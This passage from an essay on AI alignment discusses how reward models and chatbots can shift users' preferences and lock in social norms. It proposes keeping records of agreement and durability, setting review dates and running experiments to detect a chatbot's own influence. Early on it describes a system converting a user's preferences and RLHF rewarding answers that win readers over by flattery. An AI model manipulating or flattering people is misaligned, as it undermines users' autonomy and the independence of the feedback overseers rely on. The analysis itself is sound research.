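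Regular retraining might not help. Once the system has convinced Bob, he will express the same preference every time the developer asks. Similarly, if a reward model trained in 2026 shapes what people read about animals for ten years, the labels they give in 2036 won't be an independent check on the model.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count when preferences change. Standard RLHF is close to judging by a person's final preferences, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. This rewards answers that win the reader over by any means, including flattery. Another rule uses the preferences a person would have developed without the system, which doesn't reward manipulation so directly but leaves no room for helping anyone do better. A third treats one set of preferences as correct. This can work well if the choice is right, but making it requires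 a moral judgement.

The most cautious rule allows only behaviour that is at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every set of preferences the person might come to have. This rule would protect Bob, since his original self objects to being converted. But people's possible preferences often conflict so much that only doing nothing passes the test. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

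Later researchers have built on this analysis but have not found a ninth rule that escapes the dilemma. Son and colleagues give the most weight to present preferences. Tomašev and colleagues extend the problem from one user to a whole population, and suggest reducing the assistant's influence or speeding up its learning whenever users fall behind the environment. Both adjustments worked in simulation, where the researchers knew where E was. A real developer would have to decide which way society should be heading before measuring how far behind anyone was.

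### Keeping separate records of agreement and durability

A developer has to choose, but it doesn't have to base the choice on a single number. The following scheme is a proposal that no study has tested.

For each norm that is important enough, the developer would keep two records. The record of agreement would include the exact norm, the population, the date and the share of people who accept it, with separate figures for groups that the norm particularly affects. These figures should come from surveys like the one described earlier, and the developer would use a reward model's predictions of disagreement only to choose which norms to survey. The record of durability would include the trend, any age gap, the arguments on each side, what people believe others think, and what they say would change their own minds. Where evidence is missing, the developer would note that rather than use the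 level of agreement as a substitute.

| | Evidence that opinion will stay as it is | Evidence that it may change, or little evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone agrees now | Fix the norm | Apply it and review it on a set date |
| People are divided now | Present several views | Leave it to a public decision |

To *fix* a norm here means that only a formal decision can change it, not routine retraining. Disapproval of affairs is a candidate, since more than 80 per cent of Americans have consistently disapproved of them for half a century. A reward model could keep treating the deception of a spouse as something most people think is wrong. That wouldn't justify penalising answers that help someone who has had an affair, because the norm about giving such help is separate and has its own two records.

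The norm against human cloning belongs in the review box, because the steady opposition to cloning may depend on the procedure being unsafe. The developer could apply the norm for now and review it every ten years, or sooner if cloning becomes safe. The norm against chatbots advising parents on medicine doses needs a similar trigger for review, such as evidence that chatbots make fewer mistakes than doctors.

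Opinion on abortion has long been divided and shows little sign of settling, so a chatbot should describe the main positions and not choose between them. That doesn't work when the chatbot must either help or refuse, as with the earlier example of the game about overthrowing the government. We also have no record of how opinion has changed on whether it should help with that game, so a representative panel or an elected body could decide for a limited period. If the developer picked a side while opinion was still forming, its chatbot might settle the question for everyone.

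American opinion on interracial marriage shows a benefit and a limit of the scheme. In 1958 a developer would have found 94 per cent disapproval and no earlier survey to compare it with. Without evidence about durability, the developer would have put the norm in the review box. At a review in 1968, disapproval had fallen to 73 per cent, so the developer would have stopped treating the norm as agreed. But for the ten years before that review, the reward model would have penalised answers that defended these marriages.

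General agreement shouldn't be enough even for a temporary rule when the norm restricts people who reject it. A separate survey of Black Americans in 1958 might have revealed their dissent. Before enforcing a norm, the developer could require acceptance among the people it restricts as well as in the whole population. This would also rule out some good norms, since thieves presumably reject the norm against theft, and the developer would have to defend each exception with moral arguments.

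Developers have begun to write down some of their rules, which would make such records easier to keep. OpenAI published its Model Spec in 2024, and Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Tomašev and colleagues point out that written principles are easier to audit and revise than values implicit in preference labels. Anthropic contrasts clear rules, which are predictable but can "fail to anticipate every situation", with judgement, which can adapt to new situations. Tomašev and colleagues expect favouring judgement to cope better with change. That seems plausible, but outsiders will find it harder to tell when a model's judgement has shifted than when a company has edited a written rule.

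Written rules can also cause lock-in. In another extension of their model, Tomašev and colleagues add a set of values chosen by the developer. These values draw different communities towards the same position even when the communities have no contact with one another. Public input might help keep a company's values from having this effect. Tomašev and colleagues cite *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), which describes an attempt to align a language model with principles from the public. A single consultation records what people thought in one year, so the developer would need to repeat it. If the developer published a review date beside each rule, outsiders could check whether it had done so.

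### Do reviews weaken protections?

Many people would object to putting a review date on a norm that protects someone. A rule against helping with child abuse shouldn't depend on the latest survey, and each review gives the rule's opponents another chance to remove it. The danger grows with the number of reviews. If each one had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly dropping a protection, there would be a 26 per cent chance of losing it over six reviews in thirty years.

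The developer can reduce this risk by making protections harder to remove than to keep. A protection could stay in force during its review and end only if two surveys, some years apart, both went against it. If the surveys' errors were independent, the chance of a wrongful removal would fall to 0.25 per cent per review, or about 1.5 per cent over thirty years. Many national constitutions similarly require more than a simple majority for an amendment. Some protections should not depend on surveys, because the harm they prevent would justify them just as strongly if fewer people agreed. The developer should make this moral judgement openly, without citing its annotators' agreement as proof.

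This would make the reward model slower to change on protections than on matters such as politeness. It also gives people a reason to call any norm a protection. Defenders of the bans on interracial marriage could have said the bans protected children. A useful check is to ask those a norm supposedly protects whether they want it, although young children and animals can't answer.

Others will make the opposite objection, that a model which follows public opinion will be swayed by fashion or by whoever is best at manipulating that opinion. Requiring a change to persist across two surveys filters out short-lived fashions. Inviting a random sample, rather than counting ratings that users volunteer, makes it harder for an organised group to skew the results. Neither step protects against slow manipulation of the whole public, and the company that runs the chatbot is one of the parties best placed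 to do this, even unintentionally.

An experiment could detect the chatbot's own effect. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly vary what their chatbots do and follow the users over time, and that outside researchers use a browser extension to alter a chatbot's answers. To test a particular norm, a developer could give a random group of users a version that expresses no view on it, then compare their support for the norm with that of other users. If support changed by the same amount in both groups, the chatbot would probably not be the cause, although some of its influence would spread between the groups because their members talk to each other. If support held up only among people who kept hearing the norm from the chatbot, the developer would have found lock-in, and the survey showing continued agreement would no longer be good evidence for keeping the norm fixed. The experiment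 would not show whether the change in the other group was for the better.
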